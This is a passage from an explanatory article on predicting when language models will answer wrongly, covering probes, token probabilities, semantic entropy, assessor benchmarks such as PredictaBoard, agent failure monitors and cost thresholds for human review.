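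*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tested this on idioms, metaphors and expressions like "Washington" for the US government. Seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters had to decide whether an expression was figurative. A small classifier then predicted their errors from the sentence's surprisal and three related measures. The classifier was scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that it flags.

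F1 reached 98.9% for the smaller models, but a predictor can score that high by flagging everything as a failure if the model is almost always wrong. Such a predictor gets an F1 of 2e/(1 + e), where e is the model's error rate, so it would score about 99% on a model that is wrong 98% of the time. Three simpler predictors also scored exactly 98.9% on the same data, so they were probably all flagging everything.

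The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, is a better test. On four of the five datasets, the better of two classifiers scored between 6% and 34%. Measuring surprisal around the idiom or metaphor itself raised this to between 12% and 40%, but someone has to mark the phrase first. The car wash question consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order, so it has no odd phrase to mark, and its surprisal would probably not predict a failure.

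### Activations and attention

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In the simplest kind, researchers take the list of activations h at one layer, after the last token of the question, and compute

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here p is the estimated probability of success, and w and b are numbers fitted to the model's record of right and wrong answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions, and did so more accurately than the confidence the models stated in words. When models answered "I don't know", the probe's score was usually low.

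An earlier probe used attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) asked three Llama 2 models over 40,000 factual questions. They measured how much attention the models gave to the part of the question that the answer has to fit, such as a basketball player's name. When a model gave little attention to a player's name, it was more likely to get the player's year of birth wrong.

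The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 70B. "Confidence" is the probability the model gave its own answer, and popularity is based on the number of Wikimedia pages linked to the subject's Wikidata entry.

| What the model had to name | Attention | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basketball player's year of birth | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| A football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
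| The performer of a song | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The director of a film | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| A person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | not available |
| A person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | not available |

Attention predicted failures better than popularity did in all four cases where the researchers had both, though only barely for football teams. Confidence was a better predictor still in those four cases, but it is available only after the model has answered. With the 7B and 13B models, the researchers could stop halfway through the computation on likely failures with little loss of accuracy in most datasets. To use the method, one has to know which words in the question matter, which is easy for a template about basketball players and much harder for a customer's email.

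In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model's activations that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express the activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. In the small Gemma 2 models, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*, and familiar songs and cities from unfamiliar ones.

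A feature can correlate with failure without affecting it, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost every question. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models, but the results are still good evidence that name recognition helps determine whether a model abstains or fabricates.

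However, a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner. The researchers called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. This makes the separation look cleaner than it would be for obscure facts about famous people, such as the name of a pop star's first piano teacher. In an older Gemma model, a separate feature that was also active on phrases like "remains under investigation" predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

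Predicting failures from activations before the model answers is harder when the model reasons at length, because much of the relevant computation hasn't happened yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer over five attempts, at its high reasoning setting, would be correct. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, and a more flexible one reached 0.76. This suggests that the activations contain some information that a simple weighted sum can't extract.

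### The model's own estimate

One can also train a model to estimate its own chance of success. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They had a 52-billion-parameter model answer each trivia question 30 times, then added an extra output and trained that output to match the share of right answers. The model could then estimate its chance of success from the question alone.

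| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither training set included the school mathematics problems. Training on more kinds of question also improved the estimate on these problems, but it remained much less reliable than on familiar tasks.

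Calibration worsened more than ranking. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low estimates for nearly all the passages, and its Brier score on them was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. A company that used these estimates as probabilities would have withheld from the model many questions it could answer.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer. A popularity score would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

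### Token probabilities during the answer

A model assigns a probability to each token as it writes an answer. A low probability, or nearly equal probabilities for two candidate tokens, suggests that the answer could easily have been different. In long reasoning, the point at which uncertainty rises can also help. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that uncertainty spikes where an error begins and stays higher in the faulty steps that follow.

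In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning fails in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and later tokens add mostly noise to a failure predictor. In a persistent failure, the model remains uncertain throughout, so the predictor does best with the whole text.

To tell them apart, the researchers collected answers to mathematics, science and programming questions from models including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They computed five measures of uncertainty for each token, such as the gap between the two most likely options, and took the average and the maximum of each. A classifier then predicted failure from the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and from the full text. If an early portion predicted failure better than the full text, they labeled that combination of model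 and questions "committed".

Of 23 combinations, 14 were committed and nine persistent. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23, including all 14 committed ones. But a combination counts as committed only if an early portion does better, so the predictions could not have failed for those 14. The early advantage was also small, averaging 0.013 in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect prediction and equals the failure rate for random guessing. The distinction seems plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than 20 correct predictions out of 23 would normally provide.

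Each label also applies to a model's results on a whole set of questions, so a company can't use it to tell whether the next question will produce a committed failure. On graduate-level science questions, for example, Gemma 4 31B was committed and Qwen3.5 9B was persistent. On school mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B was persistent, while two other models were committed.

Across 15 answers per question from each of three models, agreement among the answers predicted failure much better than token probabilities did, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42. This held even for Gemma, the only committed model of the three. A committed model keeps giving the same wrong answer, so asking it the same question repeatedly should not reveal its failures. Combining both signals raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, too little to be sure of with 198 questions. Token probabilities were more useful for saving money, since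 with Gemma one could skip the repeated answers for the 30% of questions where the model was most confident and still catch nearly all the failures.

### Wrong answers from models that had the right one

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fabricate because they lack the right answer. They gave short factual questions to nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned (further trained to follow instructions).

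For each wrong answer, the researchers took the model's probabilities for its first token and added up those of every token that could begin the right answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin it, including "Saint", "St" and "C", had a combined probability of 0.50, but the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a different answer, with 0.31. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore get this wrong, even though it gives more total probability to tokens that could begin the right answer.

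The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right one had a combined probability of at least 0.2.

| Llama model | Wrong answers out of about 3,000 | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | First token was already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 |
| 3B | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 157 |
| 8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 178 |
| 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 |

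The larger models made fewer mistakes in total, but a larger share of those mistakes were of this kind. The Qwen models showed the same trend, with the share rising from 16% to 41%.

The last column counts only commitment failures in which the first token was wrong, so it is the stricter test of whether a model had the right answer. In the others, the first token was right but the rest went wrong, as when a model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was about to produce the economist's name, an ambiguity Yeom and colleagues acknowledge. Failures with a wrong first token rose from 3% to 10% of wrong answers in the Llama models, so the trend remains, but at a much lower level.

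Instruction tuning appears to raise the probability that larger models assign to these errors. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models and from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models. In the untuned versions, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. A rule that treats high token probability as a sign of a correct answer will therefore miss more of these errors in a large tuned model. The combined probability of the right answer can't replace that rule, because computing it requires knowing the right answer.

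Activations may still help predict failures. Before the tuned models produced any token, probes on their activations predicted errors on multiple-choice questions with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.87. For the untuned Llama models, the range was 0.50 to 0.63.

Training on human preferences can also damage calibration, as in the GPT-4 chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduced. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in one of their models and largely fixed it by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, to 2.5. If a model gives two options probabilities of 99% and 1%, the odds of 99 to 1 become 99^(1/2.5), or about 6 to 1, which is 86%. With two options, this improves calibration without changing which questions rank as riskiest, so it can't reveal an error that the model was confident about. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive training might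 do damage that a temperature change can't fix, and today's models have had far more of this training.

### Agreement among repeated answers

After a model answers a question, one can ask it whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues found that, for short answers, this worked better when the model was also shown several of its other attempts. A simpler approach is to ask the original question several times and measure how much the answers differ.

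Comparing the exact words would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings. A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and answers that do go into the same group. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group c, the semantic entropy is

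$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same and rises as they scatter. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered the same HellaSwag question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92 bits. The paper contrasts this with the token probabilities, which gave D more than 99.9%. A model with those probabilities would almost always answer D all five times, so the two measurements presumably used different settings.

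Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary. It does badly on other errors, such as misconceptions that a model has absorbed and tends to repeat. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, with five answers per question. Its AUROC was 0.58, while probes of the activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

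*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a 2025 result based on 15 answers per question. When the wrong answers varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88. When all 15 were wrong in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This drop follows almost directly from how semantic entropy is defined. Identical answers have an entropy of zero, while some correct answers come with a little disagreement, so these errors get lower entropy scores than some correct answers. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which is a problem for this method because most leading models now reason before they answer.

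### Closed models and new subjects

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its activations secret, so their customers can't use probes. Many also restrict token probabilities. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Claude models returned none. Sampling several answers to the same question needs no special access, but it multiplies the cost of every question.

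A partial workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's answer, and then to probe the open model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this to check whether an answer agrees with a source document. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.86 over three kinds of task. On question answering from another benchmark, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, but results were weaker on dialogue and summaries. The method suits a product that answers from a company's own documents, but it can't help check a fact such as a stranger's birthday if there is no document to compare with the answer.

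Even with full access to the model, a probe may fail on new subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the neurons associated with fabrication in five open models, one field of knowledge at a time, and tested each classifier on all six fields. In all five models, the classifiers did clearly worse outside the field they were trained on. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on two datasets at a time and tested them on a third, and neither kind of probe transferred reliably.

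This seems to conflict with the success of the trivia probes on other factual questions and of the name features on both films and cities. But those successes mostly involved short factual questions, while the datasets in the *PEP* test differed in both answer format and type of error. A probe should therefore carry over more readily from questions about singers to questions about football clubs than from trivia to contract law. Assessors that read only the question's text have a similar weakness.

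### Matching the signal to the failure

Most of these methods suit fabricated facts better than commonsense failures. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday have a semantic entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers. Repeated guesses scatter because nothing in the training text favors one date. If the model is open, a probe or a name-recognition feature may give a warning before the first guess. Both approaches work less well for falsehoods that appear often in the training text, such as misconceptions or the name of a former leader, because the model tends to repeat them and the subject looks familiar.

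Comparing repeated answers would have been much less useful in Wunderlich's car wash test. The 33 models that never chose driving and the five that always did would all have had a semantic entropy of zero, so the measure could not have distinguished the two groups. It could have flagged only the other 15 models.

Token probabilities can also fail to flag the most obvious errors. In experiments by Li and colleagues, most models recommended driving to the car wash only when it was far enough away. Near the distance where a model switches, the two options are about equally likely, so a low-confidence warning would work. At 10 meters, where leaving the car behind is most absurd, the model gives walking a higher probability, so the warning is least likely to appear.

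Activation probes are the most promising option for such consistent errors, given their results on TruthfulQA. This is an extrapolation, because misconceptions differ from hidden requirements and none of these experiments tested a probe on questions like the car wash one. The training and test data should both include edited versions of such questions, such as the errand to buy a gift card. Otherwise the probe may learn to flag every question that mentions a car wash.

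## Testing a predictor and choosing when to reject a question

A probe that flags every question about a car wash will look excellent if every such question in its test is a trap. Other kinds of predictor can also look better than they are for this reason, so a company should test a predictor before using it to decide which questions to withhold from a model.

### Setting up the test

The procedure is much the same for every kind of predictor:

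1. Gather questions like the ones users will ask, run the model on them and mark each answer. If fabricated facts are the concern, mark abstentions separately from wrong answers.
2. Split the questions at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, keeping rewordings of a question together. Train the assessor on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of it, and leave the test set alone until the end.
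3. Train the assessor again without some whole tasks or benchmarks, and test it on those.
4. Run some very simple predictors on the same test questions.

The data left out in step 3 should match the decision the predictor will inform. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether AI agents, which are language models plus the software that lets them use tools, will complete programming tasks. In separate experiments, it leaves out individual results, tasks, combinations of model and software, and whole benchmarks. A company that expects an unfamiliar kind of customer should look at the result for left-out benchmarks, while one about to put its model into different software should look at the result for left-out combinations.

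The simplest baseline in step 4 predicts the model's average accuracy for every question. A stronger baseline predicts the model's average accuracy on the question's task. Question length is also worth trying as a predictor because it is easy to measure.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict which questions a different model would answer correctly. These probes did as well as probes of the answering model's own activations for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions where the models' results differed, a model's own activations gave a modest advantage on facts and none on mathematics. So a customer who can't see a closed model's activations may not lose much by probing an open model instead.

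### The accuracy-rejection curve

A company using an assessor has to pick a rejection threshold, the predicted probability of success below which it withholds a question from the model. The table shows ten invented questions, sorted from highest to lowest prediction. The last two columns show the results of setting the threshold at that row's prediction, which means accepting that question and all those above it.

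| Question | Predicted chance of success | Model's answer | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.93 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.84 | right | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.78 | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.55 | right | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.30 | right | 90% | 78% |
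| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | 100% | 70% |

The accuracy-rejection curve plots the last column against the share of questions rejected. It starts at the model's accuracy with no questions rejected, here 70%, and by convention ends at 100% when the company rejects everything. The curve rises quickly with a good assessor, but it can also dip, as it does here between 30% and 50% rejected.

The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions that the company can accept while keeping errors among them within a limit ε:

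$$\text{PVR}(\varepsilon) = \max_{\tau}\,\{\,C(\tau) : 1 - A(\tau) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here τ is the threshold, C(τ) is the share of questions accepted at that threshold, and A(τ) is the accuracy among them. For a limit of 20%, the region is 70% of the questions, with the threshold at 0.55. For a limit of 10%, it shrinks to 40%, with the threshold at 0.84. Although the assessor's AUROC is fairly high, at 17/21 (0.81), the company with the 10% limit has to reject 60% of its questions.

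The 20% limit applies to the accepted questions as a group, so a question rated below 80% can still be accepted if safer questions offset its risk. Here, a threshold of 0.55 accepts seven questions, whereas a threshold of 0.8 would accept only four. Someone who asks question 7 therefore gets an answer that the assessor rated nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

The model's accuracy caps the size of the region. A perfect assessor would accept all the right answers, plus as many wrong ones as the limit ε allows. If the model's accuracy is a, the assessor could accept at most a/(1 − ε) of the questions, or all of them if that fraction exceeds 1. A flat predictor has to accept all ten questions or none, so its region is zero for any limit below 30%.

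Ten questions are enough to explain the method but far too few to set a threshold. A model that is right half of the time will get four out of four right in one case in 16. Even 60 accepted questions answered without a mistake only suggest that the true error rate is below about 5%. Choosing the threshold on the validation set and then counting errors on the test set is also safer, because a threshold chosen to suit the test questions will look a little better than it is.

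### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard from the recorded answers of 41 models. Three are versions of GPT-4o, and the other 38 are open models with up to 95 billion parameters. To make assessors, they converted each question into numbers in four ways, ranging from simple word sequences to OpenAI's embeddings. They trained three classifiers on each version: two forms of logistic regression and one method that combines decision trees. This gave 12 assessors for each model, or 492 pairs of model and assessor.

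The assessors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and first tested on another part. They were then tested, without further training, on predicting success on all 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Even on MMLU-Pro, most pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best came near 0.7. No text representation was consistently better than the others, and small language models trained for the task weren't competitive. Pacchiardi and colleagues also rescaled the Brier score to compare models of different accuracy. On this scale, always predicting a model's average accuracy scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, and the best assessors scored about 0.15.

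Only accurate models had high AUROCs. For weak models, the more powerful text representations worsened the rescaled score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning that the assessor learned patterns that held only by chance in its training questions. Luck may also contribute, because a weak model gets some multiple-choice answers right by guessing, and no assessor can learn which guesses will succeed.

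The accepted region was reasonably large when the required accuracy was 80%, but this isn't very impressive because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At 90%, the region shrank sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. With a model that is 75% accurate, a perfect assessor could have accepted 83% of the questions at a required accuracy of 90%, and 79% at 95%. The region therefore shrank because the assessors couldn't find a sizable group of questions that the model would nearly always answer correctly, and not only because the model made errors.

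The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy, so a company should compare them at the accuracy it needs. The area under the curve, which PredictaBoard also reports, averages over all rejection rates, including many the company would never use.

The results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially for calibration, and different pairs performed best. The accepted region may have shrunk partly because PredictaBoard has no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o, one version of which was the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro.

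Judging by their largest errors, the assessors may have learned to rely mostly on a question's length and subject. For one of the best pairs, which used GPT-4o, the questions that the assessor wrongly rated as safest were short, and many looked straightforward. Those that it wrongly rated as riskiest were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For example, it gave the model a 35% chance of correctly answering a long question about a shop owner who took cash from Detroit to Canada, which the model got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the estimates reasonable and attribute the surprises to the model. But an assessor that relied mostly on length and subject would make the same errors, which is a good reason to include question length among the simple rivals. Such an assessor would also probably rate the car wash question as safe, because it is short and plain.

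PredictaBoard's most useful idea may be its way of choosing between systems. In an illustration, system A has an accuracy of 66% and system B has 50%, while A's assessor has a Brier score of 0.132 and B's has 0.029. Always predicting a system's average accuracy would score about 0.22 for A and 0.25 for B, so B's assessor reduces the score by nearly 90% and A's by about 40%. If errors must stay under 1%, 5% or 10%, a company can accept more questions with B than with A, which makes B the better choice.

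That conclusion depends on having somewhere to send the rejected questions. With a limit of 10%, B can't answer more than 56% of all the questions, however good its assessor is. If nobody else can answer the ones it rejects, and a wrong answer does little harm, A is better because it gives more right answers.

### Scores on mixed tasks

A predictor can get a high AUROC without distinguishing between any two questions of the same kind. Suppose a test has equal numbers of geography and letter-counting questions, and the model gets 90% of the geography questions and 10% of the letter-counting questions right. A predictor that uses only these averages gives every geography question 0.9 and every letter-counting question 0.1.

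A random success comes from geography with a probability of 90%, and a random failure comes from letter counting with a probability of 90%, so the predictor correctly orders 81% of pairs made up of one success and one failure. In another 18%, both questions come from the same task and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC across both tasks is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

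In general,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

where w is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task, and the two A's on the right are the AUROCs for pairs from the same task and from different tasks. In the example, w is 0.18. With many tasks, w usually becomes tiny, and the overall score then contains almost no information about ranking within a task.

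The 0.90 is still a correct measurement. A company whose customers ask both kinds of question can reject the letter-counting questions and raise its accuracy from 50% to 90%. But a company that gets only geography questions will learn nothing from this predictor, and neither company can use it to get above 90% accuracy.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, measured this effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. They combined an ability score for each of 497 agents with a difficulty score for each task, and varied only the difficulty scores:

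| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the agents' actual results | 0.937 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| Shuffled at random | 0.610 |

When every task is assigned the same difficulty, the score of 0.715 comes entirely from differences in ability between agents. Adding benchmark averages raises it to 0.806, but the predictor still can't rank any two tasks within the same benchmark. Someone who saw only a score of 0.8 could easily conclude that the predictor was good at telling individual tasks apart.

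Krsteski and Meyer then compared tasks only with others from the same benchmark. Their full predictor, which used task descriptions and the uncertainty of several language models, had a rank correlation of 0.399 with actual difficulty. On benchmarks missing from its training data, the correlation fell to 0.225. Length alone had correlations of 0.086 and 0.101, respectively. So descriptions contain some information about the difficulty of individual tasks, but much less than the pooled scores suggest. They estimate that prediction takes about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running ten attempts at each.

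A company with a few hundred marked questions can check for the same problem in minutes, without building a new predictor. The check is to shuffle the existing predictor's decisions within each benchmark and score them again, which keeps any advantage from knowing the benchmark and removes any other. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained six models to decide whether they could solve a mathematics problem, then ran this check on three benchmarks. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points higher in macro-F1 than the shuffled ones, so the models had learned something about the individual problems.

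### Hard tasks and failing attempts

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one question. A predictor that reads only the question gives every attempt the same score, so its AUROC for telling good attempts from bad ones is exactly 0.5. A company that decides in advance whether to use the model needs to know which questions are hard, but if it wants to stop an attempt that is going badly, or choose the best of several answers, it needs to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

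Many signals available during an answer mostly measure how hard the question is. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, predicted the success of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 from the results of other attempts at the same problem. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the question or answer. Bulut also built a probe that uses a smaller model's activations after the first four tokens of its reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The probe was still no better than chance at comparing these attempts when applied later in the reasoning.

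Token probabilities contain a little more information about the particular attempt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested the gap between a model's scores for its two most likely tokens. The AUROC was 0.799 overall, but 99% of the pairs of answers compared came from different questions. For answers to the same question, it was 0.583. A high overall AUROC is therefore weak evidence that such a signal can detect a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right.

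*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., October 2026) examines the problem for agents, where a failed attempt can waste a lot of time and money. It begins with two programming tasks from the software project Django. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that assigns each attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task, exactly as with geography and letter counting.

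They then analyzed several large collections of repeated attempts, mostly at programming tasks. More than 99.93% of the pairs of attempts used to compute the overall AUROC came from different tasks or different models. The table gives results for 80,036 attempts by three Llama 3 models. A "turn" is one step by the agent, and the last row shows a rule that uses only the model's failure rate on the task.

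| What the predictor has seen | AUROC overall | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The predictor with the best overall figure uses no information from the attempt, but the signal within a task grows as the agent works. Attempts that end early drop out of the later rows, which could have distorted this trend, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found the rise when they followed only attempts that lasted at least ten turns.

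Published monitoring systems did no better at the start. Across the methods tested, early AUROCs within a task were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. One system originally made its predictions after a fixed fraction of each attempt, such as the first 25%. That point can't be identified until the attempt has ended, so using it gave the predictor information about the attempt's final length. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% point, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the attempt. Anyone testing a predictor should check that it uses only information available when the decision is made.

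Failures were also harder to spot in stronger models. Among 17 models, the AUROC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so strength may not be the cause, but the result is discouraging for monitoring the latest models this way.

To test how useful the two kinds of prediction are, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens and 500 programming tasks, working through the tasks in rotation solved 53 on average. Starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens used raised the average to about 167, close to the 173 solved by a rule given the true success rates. Stopping attempts that looked bad after five turns didn't help. In a separate test on 250 tasks, adding a monitor that stops such attempts to a good choice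 of tasks changed the number solved by between −4.2 and −0.6, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In that test, simulated monitors became useful only when their within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one.

The replay made choosing tasks look somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because the rules were given each task's average cost in advance and the best results relied on another model's record on the same tasks. A company facing new tasks would have to estimate both. Still, a fairly rough idea of which tasks are hard seems more useful than the early warnings now available.

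### Why ADeLe scores higher than PredictaBoard

The assessors based on ADeLe's demand ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, while PredictaBoard's best pairs came near 0.7 on familiar questions. The different mix of questions probably explains more of this gap than the use of demand ratings instead of question text.

The best evidence comes from the word-embedding assessor in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which works much like those in PredictaBoard. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.85 on familiar tasks, only slightly below the 0.88 for demand ratings. PredictaBoard also includes GPT-4o, but its text-based assessors scored no higher than about 0.7. ADeLe's questions come from 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty, while those in PredictaBoard's first test come from one. An assessor that recognizes a question's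 benchmark therefore has a large advantage on ADeLe but none on PredictaBoard's first test. That would also explain why the word-embedding assessor did so badly on new benchmarks.

Demand ratings also predict success less well on a narrow set of questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used the 18 ratings to predict success on 360 questions that each came with a passage. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the passage. The average AUROC was 0.67 to 0.69, about the same as PredictaBoard's best. For GPT-4o with a neutral instruction, it was 0.65.

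This explanation is an inference, and other differences may contribute. The two projects used different classifiers and embeddings, and 360 questions is a small set for training an assessor. PredictaBoard includes many weak models, while ADeLe's averages give more weight to accurate ones. MMLU-Pro also covers many subjects, so it involves some mixing too. Rating PredictaBoard's questions with ADeLe's scales and training on the same split would test the explanation directly. Until someone does that, a company with one narrow kind of question should expect an AUROC closer to 0.7 than to 0.84.

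### Newer assessors

Several assessors from the past year or so have better results than PredictaBoard's. The one by Ge and colleagues gives each programming task a difficulty and each agent an ability, and computes the chance of success from the difference between the two. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite its AUROC as 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. But that version uses the correct solution and the tests that check it, as well as the problem statement. A benchmark designer has all of these, but a user normally doesn't have the solution. With the problem statement alone, the AUROC is 0.786. Some of that comes from differences between agents, since giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715 in Krsteski and Meyer's data.

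Training on several models at once also helps. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one predictor on the records of eight models, and it beat separate predictors for each model by 0.041 AUROC on average. It worked well on other models but less well on other datasets, where it needed marked answers to about 5% of the new questions to correct its calibration. That is a small amount of marking for a company that changes models often. However, the predictor learned from the models' outputs, which PredictaBoard doesn't allow its assessors to use.

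PredictaBoard permits activation probes. The best AUROC in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 0.76, is higher than that of PredictaBoard's text-based assessors, but the questions were different, and an easier mix may explain part of the difference.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* adds ratings of how strongly a question pushes a model to answer without the necessary knowledge, along with ratings for other tendencies such as taking risks. On the 360 questions, this raised the average AUROC by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was negligible when the assessor had trained on all of them, but it was 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training, with improvements for 10 of 12 models. This gain is small, but the other methods' performance drops most on unfamiliar questions.

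## Deciding where a model can be deployed

When deciding how to handle a question, a company has to consider how much harm an error would do and what it would take to prevent one, even if it can accurately predict the risk of error. A 3% risk may be fine for a film recommendation but far too high for a drug dose.

### When to accept an answer without review

Suppose an assessor puts the probability of an error at p. An error that reaches the user costs C, and having a person review the answer costs R. Accepting the answer without review has an expected cost of pC. Reviewing it costs R, if the reviewer catches and corrects every error. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

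$$pC < R, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{R}{C}$$

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 2, a review is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 2%. An answer with a 1% chance of error has an expected cost of 1, so the company should accept it without review. At 5%, the expected cost is 5, so the company should pay for a review. If an error costs 10,000, the limit falls to 0.02%.

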